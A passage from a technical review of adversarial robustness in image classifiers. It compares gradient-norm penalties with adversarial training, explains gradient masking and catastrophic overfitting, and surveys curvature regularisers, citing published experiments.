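In the four-pixel example, both gradients give the same absolute map, (1, 3, 3, 1) up to scale. Neither a person looking at this map nor a regulariser computed from it can distinguish the two networks.

This matters because people draw conclusions from such maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three kinds of network, which had ordinary training, adversarial training, or adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. The smoothing blurs the network's internal feature maps with a Gaussian filter, recombines their channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the average rating of its maps, from 1 to 5, over CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images.

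| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | "Sufficient information" | "I trust the classification" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The students trusted the ordinary network least, and many described its maps as too noisy. The noise was a useful warning here, because the network was easy to fool. A network that used the saliency shortcut would have a clean absolute map without that warning, though Bhusal and colleagues did not test one.

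Smoothing made the maps more convincing without consistently making the network more robust. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version the most comprehensible and 27% chose the map from adversarial training alone. Accuracy under PGD was slightly lower with smoothing on both datasets, although on a ten-class subset of ImageNet it was slightly higher, at 13.5% against 12.2%. Bhusal and colleagues also found that smoothing made the maps more stable when the input changed slightly, but on CIFAR-10 one of their two stability measures hardly moved (2.54 against 2.55, where lower is better). They did not measure spatial frequency, count sign changes or try smoothing without adversarial training, so their results don't show whether smoothing removes alternating signs or whether it would protect a network on its own.

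An attacker does not need the map, because backpropagation returns the gradient with its signs. For the gradient k(1, −3, 3, −1), those signs are enough for the full first-order rise of 8kε.

An attacker with only the absolute values would have to guess the signs. The average effect of random guesses is zero. With 150,528 entries of equal size, the typical effect is about 1/388 of what the correct signs achieve, because the typical size of a sum of random signs grows with the square root of the number of entries. The absolute map therefore lacks nearly everything that makes the gradient useful for an attack, but this offers no protection if the attacker can compute the gradient.

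PGD could still fail if the gradient changed misleadingly between nearby inputs. Sign flipping across the pixels of one image does not cause such changes, and PGD easily fooled the network that took the saliency shortcut.

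## Penalising the total absolute gradient

The L1 gradient-norm penalty adds λ(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) to the classification loss, where g is the loss gradient. Like the edge term on the saliency map, it ignores signs, but a network cannot lower it by flipping them. In the four-pixel example, the absolute values sum to 8k for both gradients. The edge term does not limit k, but the L1 penalty falls only if the gradient's entries become smaller overall, which reduces the first-order damage in the same proportion.

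A network trained with the L1 penalty may still have gradients whose signs alternate from pixel to pixel. To first order this is harmless, because an attacker who matches every sign gains only ε times the total absolute gradient, which training has made small.

### Perturbation limits and dual norms

The first-order damage does not depend on the gradient's signs. The limit on the attacker's perturbation is the same for increases and decreases, so the attacker can always choose a permitted perturbation whose signs match the gradient's.

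Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the first-order formula to other limits on the perturbation's size in a lemma. The Lp norm of a perturbation is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. If the perturbation's Lp norm can be at most ε, the largest first-order rise in the loss is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

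| Attacker's limit | Most damaging perturbation | First-order rise in the loss | For k(1, −3, 3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: each value changes by at most ε | ε times the sign of each entry | ε × L1 norm | 8kε |
| L2: root of the summed squares is at most ε | Proportional to the gradient | ε × L2 norm | 4.47kε |
| L1: absolute changes add up to at most ε | Everything on one of the largest entries | ε × L∞ norm | 3kε |

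(The last column does not rank the attacks, because the same ε permits far more total change under the L∞ limit than under the L1 limit.)

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed limit with a cost h(δ) that the attacker pays for a perturbation δ. The attacker's best net gain, to first order, is

h*(g) = the maximum over δ of [δ · g − h(δ)]

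This function is the Fenchel conjugate of h. The usual limit corresponds to a cost of zero inside the limit and infinity outside it, whose conjugate is ε times the L1 norm. One can also start from a gradient penalty, find the perturbation cost that produces it, and train on perturbations made under that cost. For example, to get gradient maps that highlight connected patches, Gong and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the perturbation within each patch, which amounts to penalising the sum of the gradient's L2 norms over the patches. Another of their costs is zero for changes up to ε₁ and grows quadratically beyond that. Its conjugate is ε₁ times the L1 norm plus ε₂ times the squared L2 norm.

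No cost h produces the edge term in this way. A Fenchel conjugate is always convex, and a finite convex function that does not change when the gradient is multiplied by any positive number must be constant. Cosine similarity does not change under such rescaling but is not constant, so it cannot measure the first-order damage of any attack in this family.

The duality is exact only for the linear approximation. Gong and colleagues bound the error by cε²/2 for a perturbation of L2 length ε, where c limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. A small gradient does not by itself make c small.

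### The match with one-step adversarial training

When the perturbation is limited in L∞ norm, the dual of the L1 penalty is training on FGSM examples. The two methods also give the same weight updates to first order. One-step adversarial training usually treats the perturbation ε · sign(g) as a constant when it computes the update. This does not change the update, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero.

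Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the match on CIFAR-10 by training many copies of a small convolutional network with L1 or L2 penalties, with the corresponding one-step attacks, or with seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. When they plotted gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy against strength, each penalty's curve nearly coincided with that of its dual attack. PGD training gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. However, their test attack was only 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 levels out of 256, and a first-order theory should work best for such weak attacks.

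The L1 and L2 penalties were also interchangeable once rescaled. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated random values of equal variance, which would make the two norms proportional. If so, Ross and Doshi-Velez lost little by penalising the squared L2 norm, even though the L1 norm is the dual of the L∞ norm that limits perturbations in their FGSM tests.

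With larger perturbations, FGSM training can stop matching the L1 penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet with FGSM examples, starting each attack from a random point. Until epoch 43 it did nearly as well as the same network trained with an L1 penalty, with accuracy 0.8 percentage points lower under ten-step PGD. Its robustness then collapsed, and at epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network with the L1 penalty did not collapse. The two methods are equivalent to first order, so the difference must come from the finite size of the FGSM step, over which the gradient can change. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that using an Lp norm with a lower p for the training perturbations prevented the collapse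 on CIFAR-10 but gave less robust networks.

### Early results on small images

For years, gradient-norm penalties seemed clearly worse than adversarial training. Ross and Doshi-Velez got their best protection on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, by combining the squared penalty with adversarial training.

Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, tried the L1 norm on handwritten digits. They penalised the gradients of all ten outputs because the loss gradient is already small wherever the network classifies well, so penalising it would have little effect there. Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 in each of three ReLU networks (from 22.6% to 45.1%, from 13.7% to 29.9% and from 3.2% to 6.4%), with almost no change in clean accuracy. But accuracy stayed below 50% against this one-step attack, and the second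 network's results had a standard deviation of 14 points over ten runs. The researchers called this "clearly not enough to call it a robust model".

Adding the penalty to adversarial training gave mixed results. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under FGSM rose from 95.7% to 97.6% in one network and fell from 98.7% to 97.8% in another. According to a footnote, these runs used a simplified penalty to reduce computation. It sums the gradients of the ten outputs at each pixel before taking the absolute value, so opposite signs can cancel between classes. For example, gradients of +5 and −5 at the same pixel add 10 to the intended penalty but nothing to the simplified one. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, which always sum to 1, the simplified penalty is zero for every network. These results are therefore poor evidence for or against the L1 norm.

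Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, made the first strong case for the penalty. They squared the L1 norm and estimated it without double backpropagation. They computed the loss at the image and again after a tiny step along sign(g), then divided the difference by the step length. This needs only two ordinary backward passes, and it ran about 50% faster than double backpropagation on their CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other methods, one of which uses no gradients, and used the result of the strongest attack on each image.

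| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Squared L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

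Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. This understates the gap at 8/255, where the penalty's error rate was nearly 13 points higher than that of the network adversarially trained at that strength. At 2/255, the stronger penalty had a lower error rate than the network trained at 8/255, and its clean error was much lower. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 had lower error rates than either penalised network in all three columns, but it took twice as long to train.

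On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with a squared L2 penalty in 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's top five predictions, fell from 90.2% to 52.8% at 2/255. At 8/255 it was still 95.9%. They did not have the resources to train a standard adversarially trained network for comparison.

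### The ImageNet result of 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues closed most of the gap on ImageNet with a simpler objective. It has no square and no finite differences:

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

Here ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225, the standard deviation by which the software divides colour values before they enter the network. Dividing ε by σ puts the perturbation limit in the same rescaled units. The second term is therefore 1.2 times the rise in loss that the first-order formula predicts for an attack at 4/255. The full objective is 0.8 times the sum of the clean loss and 1.5 times this rise, and to first order that sum equals the loss under an attack at 6/255. In effect, the penalty trains the network against a somewhat stronger attack than the one used in the test.

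The model was an ordinary pre-trained base-size Swin transformer, trained for a further 100 epochs only on unperturbed images. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with adversarial training using three PGD steps. Accuracies at the three perturbation limits were measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
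| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| L1 penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, with slightly higher clean accuracy and 63% of the compute per batch. At the smaller limits the two were almost equal, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training might do better there if it used a smaller ε. Edge regularisation on the same architecture reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, so limiting the size of the gradient directly worked much better than shaping its pattern.

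The penalty's saving in computation depends on the method it is compared with. By the researchers' count, the penalty needs five passes through the network per batch. One-step adversarial training needs four, so it would be more efficient if it did not collapse. The penalty also takes about two and a half times as much computation per batch as ordinary training.

A larger penalty weight helped only a little. With weights of 0.6 and 1.4, and 30 more epochs of training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. At these settings, adversarial training was better on both measures.

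To test whether the penalty adds anything to adversarial training, the researchers trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the penalty applied at perturbed images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%. A gain this small is to be expected if adversarial training already reduces the gradient norm. Adding Gaussian noise to the images before computing the penalty, without any attack, raised the penalised network's accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04% (51.66% is a second measurement of the network in the table).

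The same connection between gradient size and vulnerability appears in individual images. In a publicly available adversarially trained Swin transformer, the gradient's L1 norm averaged 11 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 76 where it succeeded. In the ordinary version, it averaged 3,892 over all images.

There was reason to doubt that a penalty on training images would work on new ones, because in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, gradient norms fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured accuracy on validation images, so enough of the effect evidently carries over to new images, at least with a pre-trained transformer and over a million training images. The effect also appeared on the much smaller CIFAR-10, where a small ResNet trained with the penalty had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under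 AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 69.81% and 42.05% for adversarial training.

### ReLU and smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the much better results of this penalty, compared with similar earlier ones, to the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted input z. Older networks mostly use ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Swin transformers use GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its graph looks like ReLU's with the corner at zero rounded off.

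To test this, they replaced every ReLU in a pre-trained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, both smooth functions. This reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the networks for three epochs, including the ReLU version for a fair comparison. They then trained each for 50 epochs with the L1 penalty or with adversarial training, using the same recipe throughout.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
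|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| L1 penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| L1 penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The ReLU network trained with the penalty did not remain a usable classifier. With GELU, which is smooth, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training.

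The difficulty arises even in a network with a single neuron, a · ReLU(wx + b), and one input x. Its gradient with respect to x is aw when wx + b is positive (the neuron is on) and zero when wx + b is negative (the neuron is off). Training reduces a penalty on this gradient by using the gradient's derivatives with respect to a, w and b. The derivative with respect to b is zero whether the neuron is on or off, so it doesn't show that changing b can switch the neuron between the two. For example, if wx + b is 0.01, lowering b by 0.02 turns the neuron off and removes its whole contribution to the gradient. An update made for some other purpose can just as easily turn the neuron on.

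With GELU, the slope changes gradually. Take a = w = 1 and again let wx + b be 0.01. The gradient is 0.508 and its derivative with respect to b is about 0.80, so training uses the correct estimate that lowering b by 0.02 will lower the gradient by 0.016. This derivative is the second derivative of the activation function, which for GELU has a maximum of 0.797 at z = 0, according to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026). *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it is an infinitely narrow spike. The spike never affects ordinary training.

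A deep ReLU network has many such switches. The loss gradient also depends on the class probabilities, which change smoothly with the biases, so training has some indirect information about the biases. But this information leaves out the jumps in the gradient as neurons switch on and off. Adversarial training avoids most of this problem because it needs only the loss at a perturbed image, and the loss of a ReLU network is continuous.

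This explanation agrees with that of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who say that gradient descent is not guaranteed to work when the quantity it minimises is not differentiable. Their experiment shows how much the activation function matters but does not isolate the mechanism. They also did not tune the recipe separately for ReLU, which could matter because training with the penalty was delicate even in smooth networks. Performance crashed unless they used an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a very low initial learning rate.

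Gradient penalties can work with ReLU networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used them to make ReLU networks more robust, as did Finlay and Oberman. Perhaps the problem becomes severe only with strong penalties on large images. Finite differences may also have helped Finlay and Oberman, since a neuron that switches on or off between the two nearby images affects the difference in loss. Nobody seems to have tested finite differences on the ResNet-50 where the exact penalty failed.

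The restriction matters less in practice than it once did. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, although two of the six networks it evaluates still use ReLU for some or all of their activations.

### The corner of the absolute value

The L1 penalty itself has a corner at zero, whatever the activation function, because the slope of |gᵢ| jumps there from −1 to +1. The slope has size 1 on both sides, so training pushes a tiny entry towards zero as hard as a large one, and can overshoot. If an entry is 0.001 and each update moves it by 0.003, it goes to −0.002, back to 0.001, and so on. A squared penalty has no corner, because its slope, 2gᵢ, shrinks smoothly to zero as the entry does.

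Overshooting can produce new sign changes between neighbouring pixels, but only among entries too small to add much to the sum. It also matters less as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The penalty worked in the GELU and SiLU networks, where the corner was also present, so the corner does not prevent it from working.

In linear models, the same corner makes L1 penalties drive many weights to exactly zero. Gong and colleagues expect a similar effect on gradients, so they predict that adversarial training with an L∞ limit will produce sparse gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) supports this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave their gradients a lower L1 norm and more near-zero entries than ordinary training did, even when the perturbations were so small that accuracy was about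 the same.

But the L1 norm cannot fully explain the sparsity. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the adversarially trained Swin transformer had sparser gradients than the one trained with the explicit L1 penalty, even though its gradient entries were slightly larger on average. Almost all of the difference was in the green channel. When they doubled the penalty on that channel to imitate this, robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38%.

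### Evidence since 2024

No other group seems to have repeated the ImageNet experiment, and recent work is only indirectly relevant to it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists input-gradient regularisation among the ways to limit a network's sensitivity without generating adversarial examples, and criticises adversarial training for being computationally demanding and lacking formal guarantees. A gradient penalty needs less computation, but it also lacks formal guarantees because it penalises the gradient only at the training images.

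*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) extends the idea of training at clean images. It uses the pattern of active neurons at a clean image to find the directions in which the network is most sensitive, without computing a derivative with respect to the input. The paper argues that an attack is not needed to find these directions when perturbations are small. This is consistent with the penalty and adversarial training giving nearly equal results at 1/255 and 2/255. The paper's description of the network no longer holds once a perturbation switches many neurons on or off.

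Networks trained with the penalty have yet to match the best adversarially trained models on ImageNet. The strongest adversarially trained model that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured in 2024 kept 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, seven points more than their best network trained with the penalty. That model was a larger Swin transformer, and they did not train a network of that size with the penalty, so size may explain part of the difference.

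## How gradients that change between nearby inputs hide vulnerability

The L1 penalty limits the gradient at each training image, but it protects a network only if the gradient also stays small over the distance an attacker may move from that image. A network could instead have a small gradient at the image and a large one slightly further away. Attacks that rely on the gradient at the image might then fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking.

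### Masking by design and masking by training

Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradient to follow because it copies the label of the most similar training example. Adversarial examples still exist for such a model. To find them, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the labels the target model gave to inputs they chose, computed FGSM perturbations on the substitute, and applied them to the target.

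They tried this on MNIST against defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients near the training images. FGSM failed when computed on the distilled network but succeeded when computed on the substitute. Adversarial training had the same weakness if its perturbations were too small. After training at ε = 0.15, a direct attack at ε = 0.3 fooled the network on 10% of images and an attack through the substitute on 39%. After training at ε = 0.3, both attacks succeeded on about 1%.

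Papernot and colleagues concluded that robustness to infinitesimal perturbations is a form of gradient masking, and that defenders should aim for robustness to finite ones. This is a reason to be suspicious of gradient-norm penalties, because a gradient describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns. A designer can obfuscate gradients by adding a step without a usable derivative, by randomising the network or its input, or by chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can get round all of these by using a differentiable approximation in the backward pass, averaging the gradient over the randomness, or searching over different variables.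 Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Gradient regularisation changes only the training objective, so it has none of these design features. If a regularised network masks its gradients, it must have learned to do so in training.

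### A loss that rises like a staircase

A one-dimensional example shows how a network could satisfy a gradient penalty in this way. Let t be the distance from a training image in some direction, and suppose that the loss, apart from a constant, is

s · (t − (p/2π) · sin(2πt/p))

where s and p are positive. Its slope is s · (1 − cos(2πt/p)), which is zero at t = 0, rises to 2s at t = p/2 and returns to zero at t = p. The graph looks like a staircase with rounded steps, each p long and sp high. The curvature, (2πs/p) · sin(2πt/p), is also zero at t = 0.

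A training image at t = 0 therefore adds nothing to a penalty on the gradient norm or curvature at that point. But if the attacker's limit ε covers four whole steps, the loss can rise by sε, as it would on a straight line with slope s.

Training can detect the staircase by comparing the image with a second point at distance h. It can divide the difference in loss by h, which gives

s · (1 − sin(2πh/p) / (2πh/p)),

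or it can compare the two gradients. The table gives both results as percentages of the average slope s.

| Distance h | Slope estimated from the two losses | Difference between the two gradients |
|---|---|---|
| p/10 | 6% | 19% |
| p/4 | 36% | 100% |
| p/2 | 100% | 200% |
| p | 100% | 0% |

If h is much shorter than a step of the staircase, both methods miss most of the slope. Comparing gradients also fails when h is exactly one step, because both points are then on flat parts of the staircase.

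FGSM fails on this loss because the gradient at the image is zero and so has no sign. PGD succeeds if it starts from a random nearby point, since the slope is positive almost everywhere. Multiplying the sine term by 1.1 makes the gradient misleading, because the slope at the image becomes −0.1s and FGSM moves in the negative direction. When ε covers a whole number of steps, this move lowers the loss by sε, whereas an equal move in the positive direction would raise it by the same amount. PGD with very small steps, starting at the image, would stop at a local maximum only 0.07p away. The gradient penalty at the image would still be only a tenth of the penalty for a straight line with slope s.

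In this example, the gradient changes between nearby inputs. This is different from a gradient whose signs alternate across the pixels of one image, which can be identical at every nearby input.

### Three conditions for robustness

Finlay and Oberman derived a bound that shows what a small gradient leaves out. For this purpose, let L(x) be the network's highest output for a wrong class minus its output for the correct class. L(x) is negative when the network classifies x correctly, so an attacker has to raise it to zero. Let g be the gradient of L at x. Finally, let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which L at a perturbed image can exceed its linear approximation, over all images and all perturbations v within the limit ε. Then

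L(x + v) ≤ L(x) + g · v + ω(ε) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ω(ε)

where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g. The first inequality follows from the definition of ω. The second holds because no permitted perturbation makes g · v larger than ε‖g‖₁. An attack therefore cannot succeed if

ε‖g‖₁ + ω(ε) < −L(x).

So a network is robust at x if it has a large loss gap, −L(x), a small gradient and a small linearisation error, ω(ε). Ordinary training widens the gap and a gradient-norm penalty shrinks the gradient, but neither directly limits ω. On the staircase, the gradient at the image is zero, so the whole rise in the loss is linearisation error.

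The bound gives no firm guarantee in practice, because nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling images and perturbations and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest errors. They report that ω was small in networks trained with their finite-difference penalty.

The bound also explains how the softmax temperature can mask gradients. Suppose there are two classes, the correct logit is 1 higher than the wrong one, and a perturbation of size v can reduce this margin by v. An attack then needs a perturbation of size 1. If the network divides its logits by a temperature T before the softmax, the loss gap is tanh(margin/(2T)).

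| Temperature | Loss gap at the image | Gradient at the image | Gradient at the class boundary | Attack size needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00000008 | 10 | 1 |

The attack size stays the same because the temperature never changes which logit is higher. Raising T from 1 to 10 makes the gradient about eight times smaller, but the loss gap shrinks about as much. Lowering T to 0.05 gives a wide gap and almost no gradient at the image, while the gradient at the class boundary becomes very steep. The linear approximation is then nearly useless, so ω is large. (Finlay and Oberman write that their lower bound on the attack size approaches zero at both extremes. In this example it does so only at low temperatures, because at high ones the gap and the gradient shrink together.)

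A network can get the same effect as a low softmax temperature by making all its logits larger. This shrinks the cross-entropy gradient on images the network already classifies correctly, which lowers a gradient-norm penalty on those images without making the network more robust. On misclassified images it has the opposite effect, which limits how useful this is in training.

### One-step training that weakens its own attack

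The clearest cases of learned masking come from adversarial training with a single gradient step, as in FGSM. FGSM training minimises the loss at one perturbed image, and the network's own gradient determines where that image lies. The network can therefore reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by changing its gradient so that FGSM produces only weak perturbations, even though stronger ones exist within the limit. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, called the second outcome a degenerate minimum, because for a flexible enough network it satisfies the training objective as well as real robustness does.

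Gradient masking occurred in an Inception v3 network, a convolutional classifier that Kurakin and others had adversarially trained on ImageNet using a one-step attack. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached in an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% in the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

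The gradient's average norm was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one. Yet one-step perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4 raised the adversarially trained network's error rate to 36.3%, more than the 26.6% from perturbations computed on the network itself. A large gradient norm at the image therefore does not rule out masking. To counter masking, Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, because the network being trained cannot weaken them.

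Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded when masking appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. At first, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, gradients at nearby inputs stopped pointing in similar directions. The researchers measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation limit. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in that region and is close to zero if the gradients are nearly at right angles.

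The collapse also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so it does not require a deep network. Even a single filter could make the loss highly non-linear near the image.

Earlier researchers started FGSM from a random point to try to prevent the collapse, and thought the variety of perturbations helped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. In their tests at ε = 8/255, all with early stopping, FGSM training with a random start gave 45.60% accuracy under PGD. Without a random start, it gave 45.35% with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with the full step of 8/255. Without early stopping, training with a random start still collapsed to 0% at ε = 10/255.

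The Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with FGSM also collapsed despite random starts. At epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Swin is a modern architecture with smooth activation functions, so smooth activations do not prevent a model from learning to mask its gradients.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) also attributes the gap between FGSM and PGD to sharp curvature near the training images. However, in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) found in experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

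### Penalties on curvature and non-linearity

Researchers have tried to limit ω directly, by adding terms that compare each image with other points nearby. The table describes four of them.

| Method | What the training term contains | How it chooses the other points |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Squared change in the loss gradient | A fixed step along the gradient's sign |
| LLR | Largest error of the linear approximation, plus the change it predicts | A search within the perturbation limit |
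| GradAlign | Cosine similarity between two loss gradients, which training increases | A random point within the limit |
| ELLE | Squared difference between the loss at a mixture of two points and the same mixture of their losses | Two random points within the limit |

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proposed CURE after finding that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. They approximated the loss by a quadratic function and derived bounds on the length of the shortest successful perturbation. If c is the rise in loss that the attacker needs, G is the L2 norm of the gradient and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, this length is at least

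(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1).

As G shrinks to zero, this expression approaches √(2c/ν). With c = 1 and ν = 200, an attack of length 0.1 is enough even though the gradient is zero. With no curvature and a gradient of 1, the attack would need length 1. In the quadratic approximation, a curved loss with zero slope at the image can therefore be much more vulnerable than a linear one with a moderate slope.

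CURE uses a finite step because the curvature at a single point can be misleading. A ReLU network's logits have zero curvature almost everywhere, even if their gradients change a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a step of length 1.5 and state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a step of that length moves each value by only 0.03 levels, far less than the 8 levels of the test attack. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the same length would correspond to about 7 levels. This difference matters because a very short step misses most of the change on the staircase, but the paper does not discuss it.

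After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a ResNet-18 had 81.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.4% and 43.7%. A larger network fine-tuned with CURE had 41.4% under PGD. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later measured 37.57% with a stronger attack on a published CURE model, so most of the robustness was real.

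Qin and colleagues developed LLR. They define γ as the largest absolute error of the linear approximation within the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, γ was about 10 in networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps, and about 0.1 with four or more. They then trained networks to minimise

L(x) + λγ + μ|δ · g|

where L is the usual classification loss again and δ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties.

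Penalising non-linearity without the last term may seem insufficient, since a steep straight line has γ = 0. Qin and colleagues show that, under certain approximations, a small γ nevertheless limits the slope. A simple version of the argument uses the fact that cross-entropy is never negative. If a perturbation δ raises the linear approximation by δ · g, the opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount. The real loss at that opposite point is at most L(x) − δ · g + γ, and it cannot be below zero, so

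δ · g ≤ L(x) + γ.

If the loss at the image and γ are both 0.1, no permitted perturbation can raise the linear approximation by more than 0.2, or the loss itself by more than 0.3. This ignores the requirement that colour values stay between 0 and 1. The argument may also help explain why CURE works without a penalty on the size of the gradient. However, the last term still improved LLR's results on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

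With a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, LLR gave 51.13% accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training. Accuracy fell by 3 points from the weakest attack to the strongest with LLR and by 8 with adversarial training, which suggests that LLR left the gradients more informative. On ImageNet, LLR reached 47% at 4/255 and trained five times faster than adversarial training. But LLR finds its worst point by following gradients, so this search could also fail if the loss is irregular enough.

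Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that adding GradAlign to FGSM training prevented the collapse at all the perturbation limits they tested and brought results close to those of ten-step PGD training. Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE in 2023 for the same purpose. Its formula uses only losses, so it needs no second round of backpropagation through an input gradient.

None of these terms measures how the gradient's sign varies from pixel to pixel. A linear loss whose gradient alternates in sign across pixels has perfect gradient alignment and no linearisation error.

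### Curvature in the gradient-norm model

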